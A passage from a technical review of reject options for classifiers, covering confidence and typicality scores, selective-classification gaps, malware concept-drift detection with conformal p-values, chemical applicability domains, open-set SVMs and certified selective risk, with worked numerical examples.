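Shin and Kim also propose CANARY, a method that supplements softmax confidence with a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class. It works on a trained network without changing it.

1. Collect the features that the network computes just before its final layer, for all training images it classifies correctly. Remove the 512 directions in which these features vary most, because they mainly separate the classes and the network's confidence already reflects them.
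2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images for comparison. A high percentile means a typical distance or a high confidence.
4. Combine the confidence percentile s and the typicality percentile r into the score w log s + (1 − w) log r. The weight w is the value that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

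The weight w was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4. Suppose one image has a confidence percentile of 0.9 and a typicality of 0.01, and a second has a confidence percentile of 0.4 and a typicality of 0.5. With w = 0.70, their scores are −1.46 and −0.85, so the system would reject the first image before the second, despite its higher confidence. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.33 and −0.91, so the system would reject the second image before the first.

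CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on the main measure, but the average improvements were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4. This means that, of every 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, CANARY put 8 more in the correct order for ViT-B/16 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain among the main groups of tests was 280 more pairs per 10,000, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

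The 385 tests are also far from independent. For each of the five networks, 75 of the 77 tests apply different corruptions to the same validation photographs, and Shin and Kim chose the weight using the uncorrupted versions. Fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting, but the three natural collections, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, are better evidence. CANARY matched or improved on the baseline for all five networks on these collections.

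Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. The 70 km/h sign, which resembled the "lorries prohibited" sign, might well be such an image.

### How far real classifiers are from an ideal ranking

Even a perfect ranking cannot remove all errors at high coverage, because a system that accepts more inputs than its classifier gets right must accept some mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with this limit. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives the following accuracy at coverage c:

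1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

They call the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. The invented classifier from the opening section was right on 782 of 1,000 inputs. At 60% coverage, its ideal accuracy is 100% and its actual accuracy is 85%, a gap of 15 points. At 90% coverage, the figures are 86.9% and 80.7%, a gap of 6.2 points. Adding 200 yield signs, each with a confidence of 0.95, widens the gap from 15 points to 34 at the threshold that originally gave 60% coverage.

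Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes:

- inputs that don't determine their label
- a model too simple for the task
- a score that ranks predictions badly
- chance variation in a finite test sample
- practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift

They present the five causes as an error budget, with a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of the terms. As printed, the theorem doesn't always hold. The term for a model that is too simple compares the classifier's accuracy with the probability of label 1, but it should compare it with the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.4 at every input and the classifier always answers 1. At 40% coverage the gap is 0.6, but the terms add up to only 0.4. Using the best possible accuracy, 0.6, adds the missing 0.2. With this correction, however, the first two terms alone add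 up to the entire selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The five causes are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a budget.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Rabanser and Papernot trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and compared several confidence scores. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks reduced it most. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of predictions at all. With three or more it can, as in one of their examples:

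| Class scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Such swaps are rare because they need a particular pattern among the lower scores. An ensemble can reorder predictions more freely, because its networks can agree on one input and disagree on another even when a single network would give both inputs the same score.

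They also trained a small second network to predict from the classifier's features whether the classifier was wrong. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models, the second network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew as the classifier trained longer. The second network had little advantage over the confidence of an ensemble. A single network's features thus contain information about its errors that is not reflected in its softmax confidence, which is consistent with the gains from CANARY.

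Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they corrupted small photographs more severely. They also found that shift contributed to the gap in a cancer-detection task where the test images came from a different hospital. They leave rejecting inputs from unknown classes to future work.

### Training networks to be less confident

Another approach is to lower a network's confidence during training. Hein and colleagues proposed two such methods. CEDA adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. ACET also searches around each noise image for a similar one on which the network is more confident, and trains on that.

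Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, train a classifier on generated images that are closer to real ones. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, turns each training image into a short code. Optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, then divides the space of codes into cells, one per training image. Where neighbouring cells belong to images with very different codes, the researchers blend the two codes and decode the result into an image with features of both. Each training batch is half labelled real images and half blends, and the classifier is trained to give every class equal probability on the blends.

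The benchmark experiments compared these methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. The ideal confidence for an unfamiliar image is therefore 10%, with the probability spread evenly across the classes.

| Mean confidence on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (familiar) | 98.0% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 95.5% |
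| Uniform noise | 87.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.2% | 13.2% |
| Textures | 86.3% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 86.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 64.8% |

ACET solved the problem for noise but hardly changed the network's confidence in real images of house numbers. The blended images helped much more, though least with CIFAR-100, which shows similar everyday objects and animals to those in CIFAR-10. Mean confidence there was 64.8%, so many images could still exceed a threshold of 0.8. In the reverse test, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the new method raised mean confidence from 56.3% to 61.9%.

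The method also reduces accuracy, although the paper's introduction states that it does not. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.79% to 7.52%, or 173 extra mistakes per 10,000 familiar images, and it also rose on the other four training sets. ACET raised the CIFAR-10 error rate to 6.87%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many unfamiliar inputs a system receives and how harmful it is to accept one.

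### Token probabilities in language models

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the token (a short piece of text) for its chosen option is comparable to a classifier's confidence score. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, all released by the end of 2024, on five sets of 10,000 questions. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict errors from how a model's internal activations change between layers. It ranked answers better than token probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question set. For the smallest model on a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, it cut the error rate, averaged over all coverage levels, from 50.5% to 28.7%. But the classifier learned from labelled errors on the same kind of question, so these results don't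 show that it would work on unfamiliar ones. Rabanser and Papernot came closer to testing questions beyond a model's ability by sorting MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the gap to an ideal ranking, averaged over all coverage levels, was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 points on the quarter with the least agreement. Badly written questions can also cause disagreement, so the larger figure reflects both gaps in the model's knowledge and questions with no clear answer.

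## Studies in applications: malware over time and new chemical compounds

In malware detection and drug discovery, unfamiliar inputs turn up in ordinary use, whereas in the image benchmarks researchers decided how to change the data. Criminals rewrite their programs to avoid detection, and chemists design compounds that nobody has made before. Results from the two fields seem to conflict on predictive probability, which was a poor guide to which predictions to reject in malware detection but the best measure tested in chemistry.

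### An ageing malware detector

Drebin detects malicious Android apps. It describes each app by a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. A linear SVM then separates malicious apps from benign ones. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to detect when such a classifier has become outdated, and *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (Jordaney, 2019) reports the experiments in detail.

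When Jordaney split a collection of apps from 2010 to 2012 at random into training and test sets, the SVM found 92% of the malware. He then trained it on that collection and tested it on 4,500 malicious and 4,500 benign apps from another collection that runs to 2014. It found only 36% of the malware, labelling 2,890 malicious apps benign, but it labelled only 2 benign apps malicious.

A linear SVM gives zero weight to any feature that no training app has, which helps to explain these misses. Suppose a malicious app has three features with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the offset b is −0.9, so its decision value is 1.0. If its developer replaces the last two features with ones the SVM has never seen, the decision value falls to −0.1, and the SVM labels the app benign, though close to the boundary. If the developer replaces all three, the value falls to −0.9, and the SVM gives the same wrong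 label with more confidence.

### Conformal p-values

Transcend compares each new app with earlier apps of the class that the SVM predicts for it. It scores the apps with a nonconformity measure, which is any number that is larger for more unusual examples. The new app's p-value is the share of those earlier apps that are at least as unusual. Transcend rejects the prediction if the p-value falls below a threshold, which is set separately for each class. The idea comes from conformal prediction, whose guarantees assume that old and new examples come from the same source. Malware violates that assumption, so Transcend uses the p-value only as a warning.

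Suppose the comparison set for the earlier one-feature classifier, f(x) = x − 2, is five stop signs with feature values 3, 3.2, 3.5, 4 and 5. Their decision values are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, and their average feature value is 3.74. The table shows the p-values of three new signs under two nonconformity measures.

| Feature value of new sign | Decision value | p-value if "unusual" means close to the boundary | p-value if "unusual" means far from the class average |
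|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0/5 = 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 3.3 | 1.3 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 5/5 = 1 | 0/5 = 0 |

The sign at 12 is far from all five stop signs, but it gets the highest possible p-value when "unusual" means close to the boundary. Jordaney used this measure for the Android SVM. His experiment therefore tested ambiguity rejection, although its purpose was to detect change over time.

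### Results of filtering by p-value

Jordaney set the p-value thresholds on older apps and applied them to the 9,000 later ones.

| | No rejection | Accepted after filtering | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps found | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malicious apps missed | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| Benign apps labelled correctly | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Benign apps labelled malicious | 2 | 2 | 0 |

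The filter rejected 29% of the apps and reduced the error rate among accepted apps from 32% to 8%. Most of the missed malware therefore lay close to the boundary, where this filter could reject it. But the system still accepted 504 malicious apps as benign.

Jordaney also added the rejected apps, with their correct labels, to the training data. The retrained SVM found 94% of the malware in another 9,000 apps from the later collection. He did not compare this with adding the same number of randomly chosen apps, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing rejected apps.

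He also tested Windows malware by training a random forest to identify each program's family, with one family, Tracur, left out of the training data. He used the forest's probability, with the sign reversed, as the nonconformity measure. The forest gave some Tracur programs a probability above 0.5 for a family they did not belong to, but their p-values were all close to zero. If 99% of the programs in a known family get a probability above 0.9, for example, a Tracur program with 0.6 has a p-value of at most 0.01. The p-value is small because 0.6 is low for that family, so it would not help with a Tracur program that got 0.99.

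### A longer test on Android apps

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) criticised the Android experiment for combining two collections from different sources. By their measure, the difference between training and test malware was 697, compared with an average of 190 in data that changed naturally over time. Such a large difference would have made outdated predictions easier to detect.

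For their own test, they took about 233,000 benign and 26,000 malicious apps from a single archive. They trained the Drebin SVM on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its performance fell below random in under a year. They chose rejection thresholds on the 2014 data to maximize the F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps.

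The original Transcend method retrains the classifier once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of computing time. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested an approximation and two faster versions. One faster version sets aside some training apps to compute the p-values, and the other takes a majority vote over ten such splits. The table gives F1 scores for malware, averaged over the 48 test months.

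| Version | Accepted by p-value | Rejected by p-value | Accepted by probability | Rejected by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the original | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.410 |
| Single split | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Vote over ten splits | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Without rejection, the scores were between 0.405 and 0.483. Filtering by p-value roughly doubled them. Filtering by probability helped little, and with a single split it made the score slightly worse.

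The F1 scores of zero show only that the filter discarded no correctly detected malware, because F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier labels correctly. They do not prove, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, that the SVM would have misclassified every rejected app. In Jordaney's experiment, the rejected apps would also have an F1 of zero, although the SVM had labelled 241 of them correctly.

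Researchers still compare newer methods with Transcend, as in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) uses readable rules to describe how a family's features have changed, which a p-value can't show.

### Why the p-value beat the probability

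For a single SVM, the p-value and the Platt probability rank the apps in each predicted class in the same order, apart from ties, because both rise with distance from the boundary. For any p-value threshold, some probability threshold could therefore reject the same apps. The large gap between the two most likely comes from the choice of thresholds, because the p-value adds no information about individual apps.

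Jordaney's figures support this. He also set thresholds at matching points in the distributions of p-values and probabilities, such as the first quartile of each. The next table shows his results converted to shares of all 4,500 malicious apps.

| Threshold set at | Found and accepted, p-value | Missed and accepted, p-value | Found and accepted, probability | Missed and accepted, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
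| First quartile | 35.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Median | 7.7% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Mean | 7.7% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| Third quartile | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

With thresholds at the quartiles and the median, both measures let through almost the same amount of missed malware. The probability threshold did worse because it rejected more of the correct detections. If both measures had used the same decision values, thresholds at the same quartile would have rejected the same apps, so Jordaney must also have computed the two scores differently in some way.

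In the longer study, Barbero and colleagues drew random thresholds between 0 and 1, which may have favoured p-values. With the sigmoid from the earlier examples, a decision value of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. Only one draw in 400 would exceed that probability, and only about one in 160,000 would do so for both classes at once. P-values are spread evenly over the comparison apps by construction, so random draws cover the whole range of useful thresholds. This would explain much of the gap, but confirming it would require a comparison at equal rejection rates. The runs with probabilities also had slightly lower F1 scores before any rejection, so their underlying predictions differed slightly.

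A test on Windows programs from 2017 supports the same conclusion. Barbero and colleagues used boosted decision trees as the classifier and computed the p-value from its output probability. The p-value could not rank programs within a class any better than that probability, but it still worked better as a filter.

P-values can also work poorly. DroidEvolver, an earlier malware detector, rejects apps using a score much like a p-value, computed from a small buffer of recent apps. When Barbero and colleagues tested it, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suspect the buffer was too small to represent the apps in use.

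### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists train classifiers to predict properties of compounds, such as whether a candidate drug is toxic, from numbers that describe their structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of compounds for which its predictions are reliable. Chemists define this range either by distance from the training data, which is novelty rejection, or by the classifier's confidence, which is mainly ambiguity rejection.

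Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared the two on ten public data sets, ranging from fewer than 200 compounds to more than 7,000. They used five-fold cross-validation to test six kinds of classifier: random forests, neural networks, SVMs, boosted one-split trees, nearest neighbours and linear discriminant analysis. The splits were random for nine data sets and came from earlier work for the tenth.

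Their AUROC differs from the one in the image benchmarks. They ranked compounds from "confidently class 1" through the doubtful cases to "confidently class 2" and computed the chance that a random member of class 1 came before a random member of class 2. This table gives their SVM results on five of the data sets and the average over all ten.

| Task | Platt probability | Angle to five nearest training compounds | Mean distance to five nearest |
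|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Blocking a heart channel (hERG) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Causing mutations (Ames test) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Inhibiting a liver enzyme (CYP1A2) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Liver toxicity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Average over ten data sets | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The built-in probability, or a closely related score from a regression version of the same method, had the best average rank for every classifier. The distance measures never beat it, though they sometimes tied after rounding.

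The differences in AUROC look small because the AUROC is well above 0.5 even if a measure ranks the classifier's errors at random. For a random forest on the mutation data, random ranking would give 0.797 and perfect ranking 0.959. The forest's probability scored 0.87, which is 45% of the way from random to perfect. The best distance measure scored 0.81, or 8% of the way.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain why distance did so badly. An isolated compound may lie on the wrong side of a boundary that few training examples determined, but it may also lie far out on the correct side, where the prediction is right, and a distance measure flags both. They add that distances are hard to estimate when there are many features. Probability did little better when the classifier was weak, as with liver toxicity, because a poor model also gives poor probabilities.

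Later chemistry studies differ on whether to rely on class probability alone. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* does so, and excludes compounds with predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability of Marine-Derived Kinase Inhibitors Using Ensemble Classifiers* follows Klingspohn and colleagues in using class probabilities, but adds a distance check because its compounds might fall outside the range of the training data.

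*PROFIS* describes a program that designs new molecules by searching for those that a classifier most confidently predicts to be active. Because the search already selects for confidence, a confidence threshold would pass nearly all of them, so the program's designers used similarity to the training compounds instead. This resembles the search for fooling images, although here nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

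### What could reconcile the two fields

For SVMs, the measures that did best in the two fields, Jordaney's p-value and the chemists' Platt probability, are nearly the same because both depend on an input's distance from the decision boundary. In both fields, errors were more common near the boundary. The chemists measured only ranking, which needs no threshold, while the malware researchers had to choose thresholds on old data and apply them to new data. A probability can therefore rank errors well in one study and perform badly as a filter in another.

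The studies also differed in how far the test data were from the training data. Random splits put similar compounds in both the training and test sets, whereas the last apps in the Android test were four years newer than the training apps. Over that gap, the share of malware that the Drebin SVM detected fell from 92% to 36%. The chemistry results may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a drug project that moves to a new type of molecule.

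Barbero and colleagues' test on malicious PDF files fits this explanation. The files came from only five weeks in 2012, and their features were designed to be stable over time. Filtering by probability worked much better on these files than on the Android apps, although filtering by p-value still worked better than filtering by probability.

Both measures also catch only errors that fall near the boundary, and a malware author who changes an app enough can move it well past that. The 504 missed apps that Jordaney's filter accepted all lay beyond his threshold on the benign side.

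Finally, nearly all the test inputs belonged to a class the classifiers had been trained on. A new malicious app is still malicious, and a new compound either causes mutations or does not, so a classifier can label both correctly, as it can the drawings in the image benchmarks. Of the experiments here, only the one with the Tracur family tested inputs like the yield sign, for which every available label was wrong.

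### Limits of data from use

Studies of data from real use can't isolate the cause of a failure, because many things change together. Between 2014 and 2018, new malware families appeared, developers adopted new features, and the mix of apps in the archive changed. Barbero and colleagues call these changes "concept drift" because it is so hard to tell how much each one contributes to the errors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* cites work on the same Android data that identified which families contributed most, but a single family can change in several ways at once.

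The reported error rates also depend on the share of malware in the test data. Half of Jordaney's test apps were malicious, whereas the estimates he cites for real Android apps range from 6% to 19%. Of the apps his filter accepted as benign, 11% were malware. If only 10% of all apps were malicious and the filter worked equally well, the 11% would fall to about 1%.

The Android tests also do not show how errors depend on distance from the training data, because they did not compare the p-value with a distance measure. A review, *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, describes a more direct method, in which test compounds are grouped by their distance from the training set and performance is measured in each group. The result can depend on the features used to describe the molecules. In *Ensemble of structure and ligand-based classification models for hERG liability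 profiling*, accuracy rose with similarity to the training compounds for models that used one set of features, but not for models that used another.

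## Tests of reject options when some inputs are unfamiliar

In practice, a classifier with a reject option receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a small share of unfamiliar ones can cause most of the errors that it fails to reject. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the classifier gets all 500 wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Familiar inputs accepted | Errors among them | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | Selective risk, familiar inputs only | Selective risk, all inputs |
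|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7,600 | 152 | 300 | 2% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 5,700 | 57 | 275 | 1% | 5.6% |

Raising the threshold halves the error rate on familiar inputs but barely changes the overall rate, because most of the unfamiliar inputs that pass at 0.95 have a confidence above 0.99. The system rejects another 1,925 inputs, of which it would have classified 1,805 correctly and 120 incorrectly.

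Suppose the engineers instead keep the threshold at 0.95 and add a novelty detector that rejects 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, whatever their confidence. Selective risk then falls to 2.8%, and the detector avoids 248 errors by rejecting 620 inputs, though a detector that good is difficult to build.

### SVMs trained with a reject option

Some SVMs learn what to reject during training. Hendrickx and colleagues describe how Fumera and Roli (2002) changed the training algorithm to find two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the usual one. The SVM rejects inputs between them. Other researchers train several SVMs that give the classes different priorities, then use two of their boundaries. Those boundaries can cross, which leaves the rejection rule undefined.

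Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) changed the hinge loss instead. Let z = y f, the label times the decision value, and let d be the loss for a rejection. Their loss is

- 1 − a z if z is below 0, with a = (1 − d)/d
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1
- 0 if z is above 1

With d = 0.2, a is 4, so the loss rises four times as steeply on the wrong side of the boundary as on the right side. At an input where the +1 class has probability p, the average loss for f between 0 and 1 is

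1 + f (a(1 − p) − p)

The expected loss falls as f rises from 0 only if p is above 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the best f is therefore +1 when p is above 0.8, −1 when p is below 0.2, and 0 in between. Minimizing this loss identifies the inputs that Chow's rule would reject as well as the more probable class for the others, whereas minimizing the ordinary hinge loss identifies only the more probable class. The SVM rejects inputs for which f is close to 0.

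Both methods address ambiguity by placing a band around the decision boundary. They set the band using labelled training examples, and nothing in the training controls f far from those examples. With a band of 0.5 on each side of the boundary, the one-feature classifier f(x) = x − 2 rejects signs with feature values between 1.5 and 2.5 and accepts the sign at 12. With an RBF kernel, f approaches the offset b far from the data, so the SVM rejects all distant inputs if b lies inside the band and accepts them all if it doesn't.

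Hendrickx and colleagues also mention the opposite rule, which rejects inputs unusually far from the boundary because they may be novel. This rule would reject the sign at 12 but not the one at (4, 1,000,000), whose decision value is an ordinary 2.

### Open-space risk

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues started from the observation that an SVM assigns a class to inputs very far from any training example. They called the region far from known data open space, and defined the open-space risk of a class as

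R_O = volume of open space assigned to the class / volume of all space assigned to the class

They computed both volumes inside a large ball because the region assigned to a class can be infinite. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version of the definition, in which open space is every point more than a distance r from all training examples.

The five stop signs in the malware section's example are at 3, 3.2, 3.5, 4 and 5. Suppose that r = 1 and feature values are limited to between −100 and 100. The one-feature classifier labels everything from 2 to 100 as "stop", but only values from 2 to 6 are within 1 unit of a known stop sign, so the open-space risk is 94/98, or 0.96. Adding a second boundary at 8 lowers the risk to 0.33, and moving it to 6 lowers the risk to zero.

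A boundary at 6 would also reject a real stop sign at 6.5. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimised R_O + λR_E, where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets how much those errors count. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes the same trade-off for another type of classifier.

The strip that their 1-vs-set machine accepts has infinite volume, so the method needs a substitute for R_O, which *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) gives as

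width / ζ + ζ / width + penalties for the margins at the two boundaries

Here ζ is the width needed to cover all the positive training data. The first two terms add up to 2 when the strip has that width, and to 2.5 when it is twice or half as wide. Scheirer and colleagues reported that the method recognised objects and matched faces more effectively than ordinary two-class and one-class SVMs when the test included unknown classes.

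### Probabilities that fall with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) dealt with the infinite strip by requiring a class's probability to fall as an input moves away from the known data. Its main method, the W-SVM, has three steps.

1. For each class, a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel learns from that class's examples alone. Its score is a sum of similarities to those examples minus a constant, so it is negative far from all of them. If this score is too low, the class is ruled out.
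2. An ordinary two-class RBF SVM computes a decision value, and two fitted curves convert it into the probability that the input belongs to the class and the probability that it doesn't belong to the others.
3. The method multiplies the two probabilities and picks the class with the highest product, or rejects the input if no product reaches a threshold.

The curves in step 2 come from extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in big samples. Platt scaling fits its sigmoid to all the decision values, but here the fit uses only those closest to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. For scores with a lower limit, the theory suggests a Weibull curve:

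F(s) = 1 − exp(−((s − ν) / σ)^κ)

The fit determines the starting point ν, the scale σ and the shape κ. With ν = 0, σ = 1 and κ = 2, decision values of 0.5, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.22, 0.63 and 0.98.

This curve rises with the decision value, as the Platt sigmoid does, so on its own it wouldn't help with the sign at 12. The one-class SVM in step 1 provides the protection against distant inputs, and only because it uses an RBF kernel. Scheirer and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that a linear one-class SVM still accepts half of all space.

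According to the 2014 W-SVM paper, the W-SVM detected objects and recognised characters significantly better than earlier methods in tests with unknown classes. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) proposed a simpler version, the PI-SVM, and tested it on handwritten digits after leaving some digits out of training. UCCS, the university where the group works, describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate but needing more computation. Boult co-wrote all these studies, as well as the work by Mendes Júnior and colleagues on keeping the offset b negative, so the evidence for these methods comes largely from one group and its collaborators.

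Later methods fit the Weibull curve to distances instead of decision values. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) does this around individual training examples, so the probability of a class falls as an input gets farther from them. Bendale (2016) introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a trained neural network. It compares an image's features with the average for the predicted class and moves part of that class's score to "unknown" if the distance is unusually large. For example, if two classes have scores of 10 and 4, the softmax confidence in the first is 0.998. If the fitted curve moves 90% of the top score to "unknown", the three scores become 1, 4 and 9, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0.99.

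### Prototype and density rejectors

A prototype-based classifier stores a few typical examples of each class and gives an input the class of the nearest one. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, studied rejection rules for such classifiers. One useful score compares the distance d₁ to the nearest prototype with the distance d₂ to the nearest prototype of another class:

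(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The score is 1 at a prototype and approaches 0 at the class boundary and far from all prototypes. The next table applies it to the earlier classifier, with invented prototypes at (4, 0) for stop signs and (0, 0) for lorry signs. These prototypes also put the boundary at 2.

| Sign | Decision value | Distance to nearest prototype | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0), typical | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
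| (2.2, 0), near the boundary | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| (12, 0), far away | 10 | 8 | 0.20 |
| (4, 100), far away | 2 | 100 | 0.0004 |

A minimum decision value of 0.5 rejects only the second sign, and a maximum distance of 3 rejects only the last two. A minimum relative score of 0.3 rejects all three unusual signs. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) cites evidence that a threshold on a similar ratio helps nearest-neighbour classifiers recognise inputs from unknown classes.

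Fischer and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each prototype, which helped simple prototype classifiers most. With more advanced ones, the trade-off between accuracy and rejections was comparable to that of an SVM with the usual probability estimates. Those benchmarks measure how well a score detects errors on known classes, so they don't test how the score behaves on distant inputs like the last two in the table.

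Density rejectors estimate how common inputs like the new one were in training. A Gaussian mixture model, for example, describes the training data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and rejects inputs with a low density. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another option, which is to train a one-class model for each class. An input that fits none of these models is novel, and an input that fits two of them is ambiguous.

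Densities are hard to estimate when there are many features. Hendrickx and colleagues add that an outlier detector must give novel inputs a higher outlier score than any training example. If its scores level off outside the training data, every threshold either accepts the novel inputs or also rejects some training data.

### Certified selective risk

Engineers can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced this method for deep networks, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used a version of it to compare confidence with feature distance.

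1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels of the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration examples, m, and the errors among them, k. Find the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ. This is the upper bound on the selective risk.
3. From the thresholds whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most examples.

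If none of the m accepted examples is an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/m). For a 5% target and δ = 0.05, a single threshold rule must accept at least 59 examples without an error. Testing more rules gives more chances for a lucky result, so the method divides δ by the number of rules tested. Gogulapati tested 315, which raises the requirement to 171 examples.

He trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.92% of 10,000 test images correctly. He then scored each prediction in five ways. The first two scores were softmax confidence and the entropy of the class probabilities. The third was the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The other two combined these signals using logistic regression. As in the image benchmarks, AUROC measures how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

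| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Coverage at 5% target, 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three signals | 0.881 | 34 | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

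Distance was the worst score, and adding it to the other two made them worse. It also needed more calibration data. At 70% coverage, its error rate on the test images was 2.2%, so a set of 250 calibration images would typically contain about four errors among the 175 accepted. Distance would then fail the requirement of 171 acceptances without an error. Entropy had an error rate of 0.6% at the same coverage, which corresponds to about one expected error, and its rule passed.

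The bounds are conservative. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846, of which 15 were misclassified, and this gave an upper bound of 4.0% on the error rate. The error rate on the test images was 2.05%.

Gogulapati offers untested explanations for the combined score's poor result. Distance may mostly repeat what confidence already measures, or logistic regression may be unsuitable because it fits error probabilities and doesn't optimise the ranking. The experiment used a single training run, one data set and a very simple distance measure. He states that, despite the name ShiftGuard, the experiment included no shifted images, so it gives no evidence on which score is better for unfamiliar inputs.

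### Conformal prediction as a reject option

Conformal prediction, the source of the p-values in the malware filters, provides a different guarantee. For each possible label, it computes a p-value based on how unusual the input would be as an example of that class, then outputs the set of labels whose p-values are above a chosen level ε. If the new example and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

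Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turned this into a reject option for two classes. The system accepts a prediction when the set contains exactly one label. It rejects the input as ambiguous when the set contains both labels, and as novel when the set is empty.

The error rate among accepted predictions is not ε. A set with both labels is always correct and an empty set is always wrong, so with exact p-values the error rate among single labels is

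(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

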